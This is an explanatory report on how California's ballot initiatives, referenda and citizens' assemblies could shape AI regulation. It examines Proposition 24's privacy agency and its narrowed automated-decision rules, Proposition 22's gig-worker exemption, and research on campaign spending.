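# Citizen initiatives, referenda and citizens' assemblies as routes to AI regulation

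## How popular votes and citizens' assemblies make or influence law

In most democracies, citizens influence laws mainly by electing the legislators who write them, but some places give citizens a more direct role. With a ballot initiative, private citizens or groups draft a law or constitutional change, collect signatures for it, and put it to a binding popular vote. A referendum is a popular vote on a law that a legislature or council has already passed. An advisory vote records public opinion but is not binding. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery to mirror the population hear evidence, deliberate over several days, and issue recommendations.

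By December 2025, campaigners had filed five proposed initiatives to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and its developers with California's attorney general, the online encyclopedia Ballotpedia reported in *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. None reached a vote. The nine initiatives that the California Secretary of State (2026) certified for the November election dealt with taxes, home loans, health clinics and voter identification, among other subjects. California is still the best place to study how the initiative process works, because most of the largest AI companies are based there and few places vote on so many measures.

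### From draft to law in California

California's voters adopted the initiative in October 1911, together with the referendum and the recall (the power to remove officials before their terms end). The Hoover Institution, in *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?*, traces all three to a revolt against railroad control of the legislature. Worry about capture, in which interests control the rules meant to restrain them, therefore dates back to the initiative's adoption.

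In California, proponents of an initiative write the text themselves or hire lawyers to do it, then send it to the attorney general with a $2,000 fee, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies for the ballot within two years. The attorney general's office posts the text for 30 days of public comment, but the proponents don't have to accept any suggestions. According to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017), they may amend the text until five days after the comment period ends, provided the changes are germane to the original subject. Nobody can change the text after that.

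Meanwhile, the Department of Finance and the Legislative Analyst, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, have 50 days from filing to estimate how the measure would affect state and local finances. The attorney general then has 15 days to finish the official title and summary, which includes the estimate in bold type. Proponents must print the title and summary on every page that people sign, and many signers probably read nothing else. The estimate doesn't cover whether the measure would work, which is the harder question for a law on AI safety.

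Proponents then have 180 days to collect signatures. An initiative statute needs valid signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last governor's race, or 546,651 for the 2026 ballot. A constitutional amendment needs 8 percent, or 874,641. Because the threshold depends on turnout, a statute needed only 365,880 in 2017. Once proponents have a quarter of their signatures, the legislature must hold hearings on the measure, but it can neither amend the text nor keep it off the ballot. County officials check the signatures, usually by random sample, and the secretary of state certifies the successful measures 131 days before the election.

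Voters accept or reject the text as it stands, and a simple majority decides. If two measures pass, the one with more yes votes prevails where they conflict.

Drafters exploit that last rule. Many measures now contain a clause meant to void a rival, and opponents of a popular proposal sometimes qualify a competing measure to cancel it. In 2026 a health workers' union proposed a one-time tax on billionaires, Proposition 40, and opponents of the tax put two counter-measures on the same ballot. The tax lost by 52.9 to 47.1 percent in the count reported in Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026), so the conflict rule never applied. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) reported on 5 November, in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, that one of the counter-measures, Proposition 42, had passed and would obstruct future wealth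 taxes. Newsweek still treated that result as open five days later.

A winning initiative also limits the legislature's power to change the law later. In California, voters must approve any change to an initiative statute unless the initiative itself says otherwise. Most modern measures do, typically allowing the legislature to amend them with a two-thirds vote if the change is consistent with the measure's purpose. Only another popular vote can change a constitutional amendment.

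The people who draft an initiative also set the terms for amending it. Two of the AI proposals from 2025 differed on this point. The one from Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, would have let a simple majority of legislators amend the measure with the governor's signature, while OpenAI's would have required two-thirds. Because AI changes every few months, a definition can become outdated before the next election, and the threshold may determine whether anyone fixes it.

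### Odds and costs

Most California initiatives never reach the ballot. Proponents have submitted 2,152 initiatives for a title and summary since the process began, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025). Of these, 19 percent gathered enough signatures. Of the 401 that appeared on the ballot, 35 percent passed, so roughly one in fifteen submissions became law.

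The 19 percent figure understates a well-funded campaign's chances of reaching the ballot, because filing is cheap and many proponents never mount a serious drive. The second figure is more informative, since almost every initiative that reaches the ballot has had serious backing and about two-thirds still fail. Measures that the legislature refers to voters do much better. Between 1910 and 2024, 69 percent of them passed, against 36 percent of citizen initiatives, according to Ballotpedia's *California Ballot Measures*, which counts slightly differently. Klaus and colleagues, drawing on years of polling, suggest that voters are cautious because they often find initiatives too complicated and feel they lack the information to judge them, and so vote no when in doubt.

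Volunteers almost never collect half a million signatures in 180 days, so campaigns hire firms that charge by the signature. Ballotpedia's *California ballot initiative petition signature costs* puts the average cost for the five initiatives on the 2024 ballot at $8.46 million, or $15.08 per required signature, up from $7.22 in 2020. Campaigns collect more signatures than the legal minimum, so the price of each signature actually collected is lower. At the 2024 rate, qualifying a statute in 2026 would have cost about $8.2 million. Advertising costs more. The campaigns over the 14 propositions of November 2026 spent nearly $1 billion, a record, according to the Ceres Courier's *How the state voted on 14 propositions*.

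Citizen initiatives can pass reforms that legislators are unlikely to impose on themselves, such as term limits or independent redistricting. They also let citizens bypass a legislature that an industry controls. But the cost of getting a measure on the ballot favours unions, business associations and rich individuals, who least need another way to influence the law. And because no committee revises the text, any mistakes in it become law if the measure passes.

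### The right to withdraw

Until 2014, proponents of a California initiative could withdraw it only before they submitted their signatures. Senate Bill 1253, which Governor Jerry Brown signed on 28 September 2014, let them withdraw it until the secretary of state certifies it for the ballot. According to the League of Women Voters of California's *Governor Brown signs ballot reform measure*, the bill's sponsor, Senate leader Darrell Steinberg, argued that this would make room for compromise between the legislature and the proponents.

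The 2014 change made room for a good deal of bargaining. A group that has delivered 600,000 valid signatures in May still faces months of expensive campaigning and, on the historical record, a less than even chance of winning. Legislators face a text they didn't write and may not be able to amend if it passes. Both sides would often prefer an ordinary bill. Before 2014, the group had nothing to offer at this stage because it couldn't call off the vote. Now it can do so until the certification date, which sets a deadline for the talks.

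California's Elections Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects initiative proponents if legislators go back on a deal. Proponents may file a withdrawal that takes effect only if a particular published version of a bill becomes law before certification. If legislators amend the bill after the notice is filed, the notice lapses and the initiative remains active. Proponents may legally trade a withdrawal for legislation, but trading it for money is a crime, according to Capitol Weekly's *California Legislature can negotiate measures off the ballot*.

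In California in 2024, twelve initiatives gathered enough signatures, but only five went to the voters. Proponents withdrew six, and the state supreme court removed one. Proponents withdrew another five in 2026, bringing the total since 2014 to 19, by Ballotpedia's count. The largest deal that year was between Uber and the state's trial lawyers. Uber had qualified a measure to limit lawyers' fees and what crash victims could recover for medical costs; the lawyers had qualified one to increase the company's liability for sexual misconduct against riders and drivers. Uber had set aside $78 million for the campaign and the lawyers had raised about $77 million, CalMatters (2026) reported. Both sides dropped their measures in June in exchange for a compromise bill.

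It is hard to say in general whether these negotiations improve the law. A negotiated bill passes through the legislature, which can correct it later by ordinary majority. But the negotiators are whoever could pay for a signature drive, and the hundreds of thousands of people who signed have no say in the bargain. Since 2014, every petition has had to carry a notice warning signers that the proponents may withdraw the measure.

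### Referenda and advisory votes

A referendum lets citizens challenge a law that the legislature has already passed. In California, opponents of a new statute have 90 days from its enactment to gather as many signatures as an initiative statute needs, and they cannot challenge urgency measures or tax levies. Swiss citizens can also force a vote on a new federal law by collecting signatures. Referenda are attractive because voters judge a text that legislators have debated and amended, and because governments must expect to defend their laws in public. However, a referendum can only block a law. In California a successful petition also suspends the law until the vote, so an industry can delay a law by funding a petition even when it expects to lose. Tobacco companies did this with the state's 2020 ban on flavoured tobacco. The signature drive cost $13.7 million, and the ban did not take effect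 until voters upheld it in November 2022.

Advisory votes are cheaper and carry less risk of bad drafting, because no legal text takes effect. A council can use one to find out what residents think of a project. But the body that calls the vote usually picks the wording and may ignore the result, though it sometimes finds that it can't. Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union was advisory in law, but Parliament felt bound by it, even though no text specified what kind of departure voters had chosen.

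### Choosing an assembly by lottery

Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery, a method called sortition. A plain lottery rarely produces a representative assembly, because most people decline the invitation and those who accept differ from those who don't. Organisers correct for this by stratifying, which means dividing the volunteers into groups and fixing the number of seats each group gets.

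In an imaginary town, 40 percent of adults have a university degree. Organisers of a 50-person assembly post invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen residents, and 400 accept. Graduates are more likely to accept, so 280 of the 400 have degrees.

| | Share of the town | Volunteers | Expected seats, plain lottery | Seats, stratified lottery | Each volunteer's chance when stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
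| Degree | 40% | 280 | 35 | 20 | 1 in 14 |
| No degree | 60% | 120 | 15 | 30 | 1 in 4 |

Drawing 50 names from the whole pool of volunteers would give graduates about 35 seats, far more than their share of the town. Drawing 20 names from the graduates and 30 from the rest restores the town's proportions. Stratifying the draw this way would help even if the volunteers were representative, because a sample of 50 is small enough to be unbalanced by chance. A plain draw from the whole town would produce anywhere from 14 to 26 graduates in about 94 cases out of 100.

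Assemblies balance several traits at once, commonly age, sex, region and education. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations, too many for 50 seats, so organisers set a quota for each trait separately and use software to find panels that meet all the quotas. Quotas can't correct for differences they don't measure. If the people who volunteer for an assembly on AI are unusually worried or unusually enthusiastic about AI, the panel will be too, however well it matches the census. Some organisers therefore use the sign-up form to ask volunteers about their attitudes to the topic.

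Supporters value assemblies because members get time, expert witnesses they can question, and contact with people unlike themselves, all of which voters lack. Assemblies also don't require anyone to raise millions to collect signatures. Critics object that 50 unelected people have no mandate to bind everyone else and can't be voted out. Most assemblies therefore only make recommendations, and the authority that commissions one usually sets the question, appoints the organisers and decides what to do with the recommendations. Assemblies can also be captured through the agenda and the choice of witnesses.

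### Five questions

Five questions are more useful than labels such as "direct" or "participatory" for working out who actually controls a rule. They apply equally to a ballot measure and to a panel of 50 residents.

1. Who wrote the text, or, where there was no text, who chose the question?
2. Who paid for the signatures, the campaign or the meetings, and did the payer stand to gain?
3. What did the people who decided know about the subject, and who selected the information they got?
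4. What legal force did the result have?
5. Who can change the result later, and by what majority?

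## California's privacy initiatives and the automated-decision rules that followed

California's rules on automated decisions grew out of a privacy initiative that never reached the voters. In October 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, and Mary Ross, a former CIA analyst, filed a measure that would have let Californians find out what personal information a business held about them and stop the business from selling it. Mactaggart gave $3 million of the $3.05 million the campaign raised, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*. Opponents raised $2.15 million, mostly in gifts of about $200,000 each from companies and trade groups, including Google, Facebook and AT&T.

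The campaign submitted 625,000 signatures in May 2018, far more than it needed. The measure qualified for the ballot on 25 June, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018), which left the proponents three days to withdraw it. Mactaggart had promised to do so if a privacy bill became law in time. Legislators received the amended bill a day before the deadline, Capitol Weekly reported, and passed it by 69 votes to 0 and 36 to 0 in the two chambers. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 June, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative the same day.

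The new law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, went further than the initiative in letting people have their data deleted, but it was otherwise more favorable to businesses. They got 30 days to fix a violation before paying a fine, faced smaller damages in court, and could give better terms to customers who let them sell their data. They also benefited because legislators could amend the law by a simple majority. Legislators soon published a first round of changes, which the sponsors had expected when they made the deal, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. More bills followed in 2019, and Mactaggart went back to the ballot. He told the San Francisco Chronicle, "There is basically unlimited resources on one side of the fight."

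### Proposition 24

The second initiative, Proposition 24, passed on 3 November 2020 with 56.2 percent of the vote. Mactaggart gave $6.5 million of the $6.55 million raised for it, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*, and the committees against it raised $34,440.

The technology companies that had paid to fight the 2018 initiative mostly stayed out of this campaign. Much of the opposition came from groups that normally campaign for privacy, including the ACLU of California and the Consumer Federation of California. Ross opposed it too. Opponents wrote in the California Secretary of State's voter guide that the measure's 52 pages were full of giveaways to technology companies. The San Francisco Chronicle's editorial board took the companies' silence as a sign that the measure wouldn't hurt them much. That may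 be right, though companies also stay out of campaigns they expect to lose.

Voters learned almost nothing about automated decisions from the official material. Neither the 93-word ballot summary nor the main arguments for and against in the voter guide mention them. *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* itself lists them as one of 22 subjects for regulation. This item calls for rules that would let people find out how businesses use automated decision-making, including profiling, and opt out of it. Businesses would also have to explain the logic of such decisions to people who ask. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes this item as essentially a placeholder.

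The measure created the California Privacy Protection Agency, with a five-member board, to fill in the details. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Whoever appointed a member can remove them at any time, and no member can serve more than eight years. The measure itself appropriates $10 million a year for the agency, adjusted for the cost of living, so that legislators can't cut off its funding by leaving it out of the budget.

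Legislators may amend the act by a simple majority of each house, with the governor's signature, but only if the change is consistent with the act's stated purpose and furthers it. That purpose is to strengthen consumers' privacy, so in principle the legislature can add protections but not remove them. The Bakersfield Californian complained in 2020 that the wording was hopelessly vague, with some justification, since the same statement of purpose also requires "attention to the impact on business and innovation". A court would have to decide whether a disputed bill qualified.

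So far legislators have used the power mostly as Mactaggart hoped. Since January 2025 the act has covered both data about people's brain activity and personal information held in AI systems that can output it. In September 2026 the governor signed a bill the agency had sponsored to extend the right to deletion, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

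### Writing the rules

Proposition 24 gave the California Privacy Protection Agency until 1 July 2022 to finish its regulations, but the agency adopted the ones on automated decisions three years late. It published a first draft on 27 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*, and held three public sessions on it in May 2024. The agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* gives the rest of the timeline. The agency formally proposed the regulations on 22 November 2024, its board adopted the final text on 24 July 2025, and the state office that reviews regulations approved it that September. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

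The automated-decision rules apply only to businesses that are large or deal heavily in data. A business must meet at least one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan gives as about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. It must also use software to make a "significant decision", which means providing or denying someone lending, housing, education, work or health care.

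The main difficulty is deciding when software makes a decision. Under the rules, it does so only if it replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, meaning that the business acts on the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to decide otherwise. The rules apply if a bank's software rejects loan applications that nobody looks at, but not if a loan officer who understands the score reads the file and can overrule the software, even if the officer follows the score nearly every time.

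A bank that falls under the rules must tell applicants, before or when it collects their data, how the system works and what will happen if they opt out. It must then either decide their case some other way if they opt out, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Applicants can also ask how the system used their information and what it produced. One exception is that an employer needn't offer an opt-out from a tool that only assesses whether someone can do the job, provided that the tool works and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

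The same package requires annual cybersecurity audits, phased in by 2030. It also requires risk assessments, in which a business weighs the benefits of a risky use of personal data against the harm to the people concerned.

### What the agency cut

The 2024 proposal reached much further. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) records the changes.

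| | Proposal, November 2024 | Rules adopted, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Replaces human decisions or substantially facilitates them | Replaces or substantially replaces them |
| Decisions | Lending, housing, education, work, health care, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Lending, housing, education, work, health care |
| Profiling for behavioural advertising | Covered | Dropped |
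| Training automated systems on personal data | Notice, opt-out and risk assessment | Risk assessment only, for fewer uses |
| Risk assessments | Businesses file an abridged version | Businesses file counts, data categories and a certification, and hand over full reports on request |

The change from "facilitates" to "replaces" probably matters most. The proposal would have covered software that ranks job applicants for a manager who then chooses among them, but the final rules usually won't. The agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, reasoning that the rules apply to personal data whether or not an AI system processes it. Its staff estimated that the changes would cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90 percent of the businesses originally covered, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*.

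Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director, said that businesses and their representatives had written 90 percent of the comments on the draft before the 2024 sessions. In February 2025, 18 legislators wrote to the agency on official letterhead, asking it to start again. The lead signer confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule*, 2025).

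On 4 April the board narrowed the definitions and dropped the limits on advertising and AI training. Mactaggart, by then a board member, gave a practical reason for the changes. If the board passed the rules as they stood, he said, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties" (Bloomberg Law, *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure*, 2025). He also worried that lawsuits would overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork, and that companies might persuade Congress to override California's law.

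Governor Gavin Newsom's intervention became public later that month in a letter. He wrote that the agency could carry out Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. The letter can't have caused the board's main cuts, which came earlier, but Newsom also wrote that his office had been raising its objections with staff for a year. The board unanimously approved the weaker text in early May and adopted it in July without further substantive changes.

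Both sides claimed to speak for the voters. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* argued that Proposition 24 had created the agency to enforce privacy law, not to regulate AI. A coalition of unions and privacy groups, in a letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), urged the agency to proceed as voters had directed. Consumer Watchdog, which had backed Proposition 24, complained in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that voters had chosen protections that large companies hadn't watered down.

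The measure names automated decisions, so the Chamber is wrong about them on the text. Its case is better on AI training, which the opt-out mandate doesn't mention. The official material told voters little about the subject, so appeals to their intent don't help either side much. The act also instructs the agency to consider the impact on business, which made cutting costs a legitimate reason to narrow the rules, but it doesn't specify how much privacy to give up for lower costs.

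### Enforcement in late 2026

The automated-decision rules are untested because compliance begins in January. The California Privacy Protection Agency's record of enforcing the rest of the act is modest but growing. *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026) lists settlements with Honda, the clothing company Todd Snyder, Tractor Supply, PlayOn Sports, Ford and LocateSmarter between March 2025 and August 2026. Those cases involved practices such as demanding too much information from people who made privacy requests, or ignoring browser signals that opted them out of data sales. In November 2026 Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million, according to the agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Other penalties are much smaller. One data broker paid $36,400, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory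 Heat On Data Brokers*.

The rules on automated decisions will be harder to enforce than those on browser signals. Anyone can check whether a website obeys a signal, but finding out whether a loan officer really reviews a score requires inspecting the bank's internal practices. The agency can audit businesses and subpoena records. In July 2026 it began its first audit of a whole sector, covering how delivery, transport and other gig-economy platforms handle customers' and workers' data (Law360, *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*).

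The board is already reconsidering the text. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November included possible amendments to the sections on opting out of automated decisions and on access to information about them.

### Whether the fight over capture only moved

Under Proposition 24, voters set the purpose and created a specialist agency to write the technical rules, a division of work that suits a fast-moving technology. Voters in 2020 didn't have to define automated decision-making two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the agency can revise its definition without another campaign. It has said it may revisit both the definition and the list of significant decisions.

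One objection, supported by a good deal of evidence, is that this only moves the contest over regulatory capture to the agency, where fewer people are watching. The amendment clause prevents legislators from passing a bill that weakens the act, but 18 of them still pressed the agency to write weaker rules. The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members and can remove them at will. Soltani and Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting, both left in the months before the cuts. A new governor takes office days after compliance begins and will have the same power over those two seats.

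Still, ordinary regulatory capture doesn't explain Mactaggart's vote for the narrower rules, since he had spent about $9.5 million of his own money on the two initiatives. He seems to have been worried about litigation, and $10 million a year is a small budget for defending against companies that can sue repeatedly. Guaranteed funding protects the agency from a hostile legislature but doesn't give it the resources of the businesses it regulates.

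It is also unclear whether legislators would have done better at keeping strong rules. Colorado, like California, ended up with less than it had first proposed. Its legislature passed an AI law in 2024, then repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, which also begins on 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the new law is broader than California's rules in some ways, since it has no size threshold and covers software that only guides or assists a decision, if the output materially affects the result. California's rules go further in requiring an opt-out or a human appeal.

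Anyone drafting an AI initiative may learn more from comparing two parts of Proposition 24. The measure created a statutory right to correct personal information, which the agency can't repeal. But it set no minimum for the rules on automated decisions, so the agency was free to exclude software that advises a manager who makes the final choice, and did so.

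## Proposition 22: a law written and paid for by the companies it governs

On 3 November 2020, Californians approved both Proposition 24 and Proposition 22. Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash had put Proposition 22 on the ballot to settle the legal status of their drivers. It is California's clearest recent case of regulatory capture through a ballot initiative.

The companies were trying to escape the "ABC test" for deciding who is an employee, which the California Supreme Court adopted in 2018 and legislators wrote into statute the next year as Assembly Bill 5. Under the test, a company can treat a worker as an independent contractor only if it shows that (A) the worker is free from its control, (B) the work falls outside its usual business, and (C) the worker has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A company that sells rides would have obvious difficulty showing (B)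 for its drivers. Employees get a minimum wage, unemployment insurance, paid sick leave and compensation for injuries at work, and contractors generally don't.

On 30 August 2019, before the bill passed, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash each put $30 million into campaign accounts, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*. Lyft's spokesperson said the companies still hoped for a deal with legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 18 September without an exemption for the companies, and their campaign filed the initiative six weeks later.

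### The campaign

The yes campaign raised $205.4 million, nearly all of it from Uber ($59.5 million), DoorDash ($52.1 million), Lyft ($49 million), Instacart ($31.6 million) and Postmates ($13.3 million). Opponents, mostly unions, raised $18.9 million. It was the most expensive ballot measure fight in California's history up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California's ballot measure battles*. The measure passed with 58.6 percent of the vote, and the companies contributed about $21 for each yes vote.

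The companies also had an advertising channel that the unions couldn't match. PBS's *Uber, Lyft spend big, win in California vote about drivers* reported that they put campaign messages in their own apps, where both customers and drivers saw them.

Voters were also under pressure because Uber and Lyft had threatened to pull out of California. On 22 October an appeals court upheld an order requiring the companies to stop treating drivers as contractors, with 30 days to comply unless Proposition 22 passed. Anyone who relied on the companies had a practical reason to vote yes, whatever they thought of the advertisements.

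Voters got a blunt description of the measure. The attorney general, who was suing Uber and Lyft at the time, titled it "Exempts App-Based Transportation and Delivery Companies from Providing Employee Benefits to Certain Drivers". The state's quick guide included the opponents' charge that the companies were "writing their own exemption to California law" (California Secretary of State, 2020). It is hard to argue that nearly ten million people had no idea who was behind the measure. But neither the title nor the summary mentioned how hard the measure would be to change.

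### What drivers got

Under Proposition 22, app-based drivers are contractors as long as the company doesn't set their hours, make them accept particular jobs or stop them working for competitors. In return, the companies must provide some benefits that contractors don't normally get, including accident insurance and guaranteed minimum earnings.

The floor is 120 percent of the minimum wage for "engaged time", plus 30 cents a mile (adjusted for inflation after 2021). Engaged time runs from accepting a request to completing it, so waiting for the next one doesn't count. Suppose the minimum wage is $15 and a driver is logged in for 40 hours a week, 24 of them engaged, and drives 300 miles on jobs. The floor is 24 × $18 plus $90, which is $522, or about $13 per hour logged in, before fuel and wear on the car. An employee paid for all 40 hours would earn at least $600, and the employer would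 normally have to reimburse car costs too.

The health subsidy depends on engaged time too. Drivers who average at least 25 engaged hours a week get 82 percent of an average premium on the state's insurance exchange, and those who average between 15 and 25 get 41 percent. The driver in the example works 40 hours a week but gets the smaller amount. Capital & Main, a news site critical of the measure, also noted that it undid local laws protecting drivers during the pandemic.

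How much worse off this leaves drivers depends on how many would have kept the work as employees. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company would have had full-time jobs for only a small fraction of them. The Yes campaign said that drivers preferred to be contractors by four to one. Both claims came from the side that stood to gain, but flexible hours do matter to people who fit driving around another job.

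### Seven-eighths

Legislators can amend Proposition 22 only if seven-eighths of each house agrees and the change furthers the measure's purpose. That means 70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators, so six senators can block any amendment. The threshold is a simple majority for Proposition 24 and two-thirds in OpenAI's chatbot proposal.

Even a seven-eighths vote of the legislature can't change the section on drivers' status. Under one clause, any amendment to that section counts as not furthering the measure's purpose, so only voters can change it. Under another, if a court strikes down contractor status, the rest of the measure falls too, including the earnings floor and the subsidies, so a driver who sued over status was putting those benefits at risk.

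Drivers and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) challenged Proposition 22 in court. California's constitution gives the legislature power over workers' compensation "unlimited by any provision of this Constitution", and they argued that an ordinary initiative couldn't take a group of workers out of that system. A trial judge agreed in August 2021 and threw out the whole measure. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in March 2023. In *Castellanos v. State of California*, decided on 25 July 2024, the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the section on drivers' status. Justice Liu reasoned that voters share the legislature's power over workers' compensation, however broad that power is.

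In upholding Proposition 22, the court expressly declined to decide whether the amendment rule could stop legislators from later extending workers' compensation to drivers. According to the Federalist Society's *California Supreme Court Upholds Prop 22*, nobody had yet passed a law that would raise the question.

The appeals court had also struck out two clauses that stretched the definition of an amendment. One covered any law that let an organisation represent drivers in dealing with the companies, which made union rights subject to the seven-eighths vote requirement even though the measure didn't otherwise deal with unions.

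Legislators used that opening to pass Assembly Bill 1340, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It lets ride-hailing drivers, but not delivery drivers, unionise and bargain collectively while remaining contractors. The bill was part of a deal between the companies, the SEIU and legislative leaders. In exchange, Senate Bill 371 cut the insurance that Uber and Lyft must carry for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured motorists. So legislators could help drivers within Proposition 22, but only in limited ways.

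### What research has found about money

For a long time most political scientists thought that money did not buy laws, at least when it was spent on campaigns in favour of a measure, though an outcome like this looks like proof that it does.

Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) is the standard work on the question. The title refers to the complaint that wealthy interests have captured the device reformers created to restrain them. Gerber surveyed interest groups and examined campaign finance records from 168 ballot measure campaigns in eight states, separating economic groups, such as businesses and professional associations, from citizen groups with broad membership. Economic groups could often defeat other people's measures and pressure politicians with the threat of a vote, but they seldom managed to pass new laws that voters didn't already like. Citizen groups did better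 at passing laws, with much less money.

Daniel Lowenstein, a law professor, had similarly found in 1982 that heavy one-sided spending against a California measure usually defeated it, while heavy spending in favour worked far less reliably. Voters' tendency to vote no when in doubt would explain this, since opponents only have to raise doubts, while supporters have to convince people that a long, unfamiliar text is a good idea.

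But the comparison is flawed because campaigns choose how much to spend. Suppose one measure starts with 60 percent support, so its backers spend $5 million and win with 59 percent. Another starts at 45 percent, so its backers spend $40 million, raise support to 49 percent and lose. Comparing the two results would make spending in favour look useless or even harmful, though the $40 million gained four points. Opponents, by contrast, are most likely to spend when they have a chance of winning, which makes their spending look more effective than it is.

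Thomas Stratmann's *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006) examines television advertising on California propositions between 2000 and 2004. Advertisements about a measure run more heavily in some parts of the state than in others, so Stratmann could compare votes on the same measure across places and control for its overall popularity. Advertising on both sides moved votes, and advertising in favour was at least as effective as advertising against. The method is still open to the objection that campaigns buy airtime where they expect it to work.

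John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser used a different method in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), which covers California propositions from 1976 to 2004. They relied on instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how much a campaign spends but not how popular its measure is, and checked their results against early polls for a subset of measures. They found that spending in favour of a citizen initiative substantially raised its chance of passing, and that opposition spending substantially lowered it.

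I think the later studies are more convincing on whether supporters' spending works. They are consistent with Gerber's observation that businesses often lose when they propose laws, since a campaign can gain several points and still lose, but they weaken the conclusion that a business can't win a yes vote by spending. Their data end in 2004, well before any campaign raised $200 million, and the hundredth million may not have as much effect as the first.

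All of this research also covers only measures that reached the ballot, so it misses proposals that failed to qualify because collecting signatures cost too much.

### Two elections since

The results since 2020 are mixed enough to support either view if one picks the right measure.

| Measure | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prop 22 (2020), app-based drivers | $205.4m for, $18.9m against | Passed, 58.6% |
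| Props 26 and 27 (2022), sports betting | $463.4m, all sides | Both failed |
| Prop 30 (2022), tax on the rich for electric vehicles | $44m for, $26m against | Failed |
| Prop 40 (2026), billionaire tax | Opponents outspent supporters over 10 to 1 | Failed, 47.1% yes |
| Prop 42 (2026), limit on future wealth taxes | $159m for | Leading with 54% when nearly 60% of votes were in |
| Prop 45 (2026), faster environmental reviews | About $38.6m for | Failed, about 44% yes |

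The 2022 betting measures drew more money than any others in California since at least 1999, according to Ballotpedia's *Support and opposition campaigns amassed $724.8 million in California* (2023), but much of it paid for attacks on them. Proposition 30 is a closer parallel to Proposition 22. Lyft, which faced a state mandate to move its drivers to electric cars, gave at least $45 million to support the measure, as Fox Business' *California voters reject a tax-the-rich ballot measure in midterm elections* (2022) reported. Newsom called it a "cynical scheme" by the company, and voters rejected it. Even a great deal of money may not be enough against influential opponents, according to Los Angeles Times' *Money for nothing and other tales of how California propositions fared* (2022).

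Proposition 45 was the industry-backed measure that failed in November 2026. It would have set deadlines for environmental reviews and lawsuits over housing, water, broadband and transit projects, according to *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (Reyes-Velarde, 2026). The Chamber of Commerce, the largest utilities and data centre developers backed it. Opponents said it would let data centres avoid a thorough review, according to *California Voters Reject Polluters-Backed Proposition 45* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026), which put the no vote at roughly 56 percent with three-quarters of the ballots counted. Four supporting committees had reported about $38.6 million by 22 October (California Secretary of State, 2026), though some of that may be transfers between them.

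So a well-funded business coalition can lose. Its money may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how the measure would have fared without it. The election was also bad for business-friendly causes. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and analysts cited in SEJ's *Voters Reject Industry-Backed Ballot Measures With Big Environmental Stakes* (2026) counted the spread of data centres among voters' grievances.

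The billionaire tax looks like a textbook case of money defeating a measure. Its opponents spent more than ten times as much as its supporters, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026) reported that the main opposing group, Building a Better California, raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Not all of that went against the tax, because the group also sponsored a committee for another measure, according to Independent Voter News' *Billionaires, Voter ID, Uber, and More*. The tax lost by under six points, a gap that advertising could plausibly explain.

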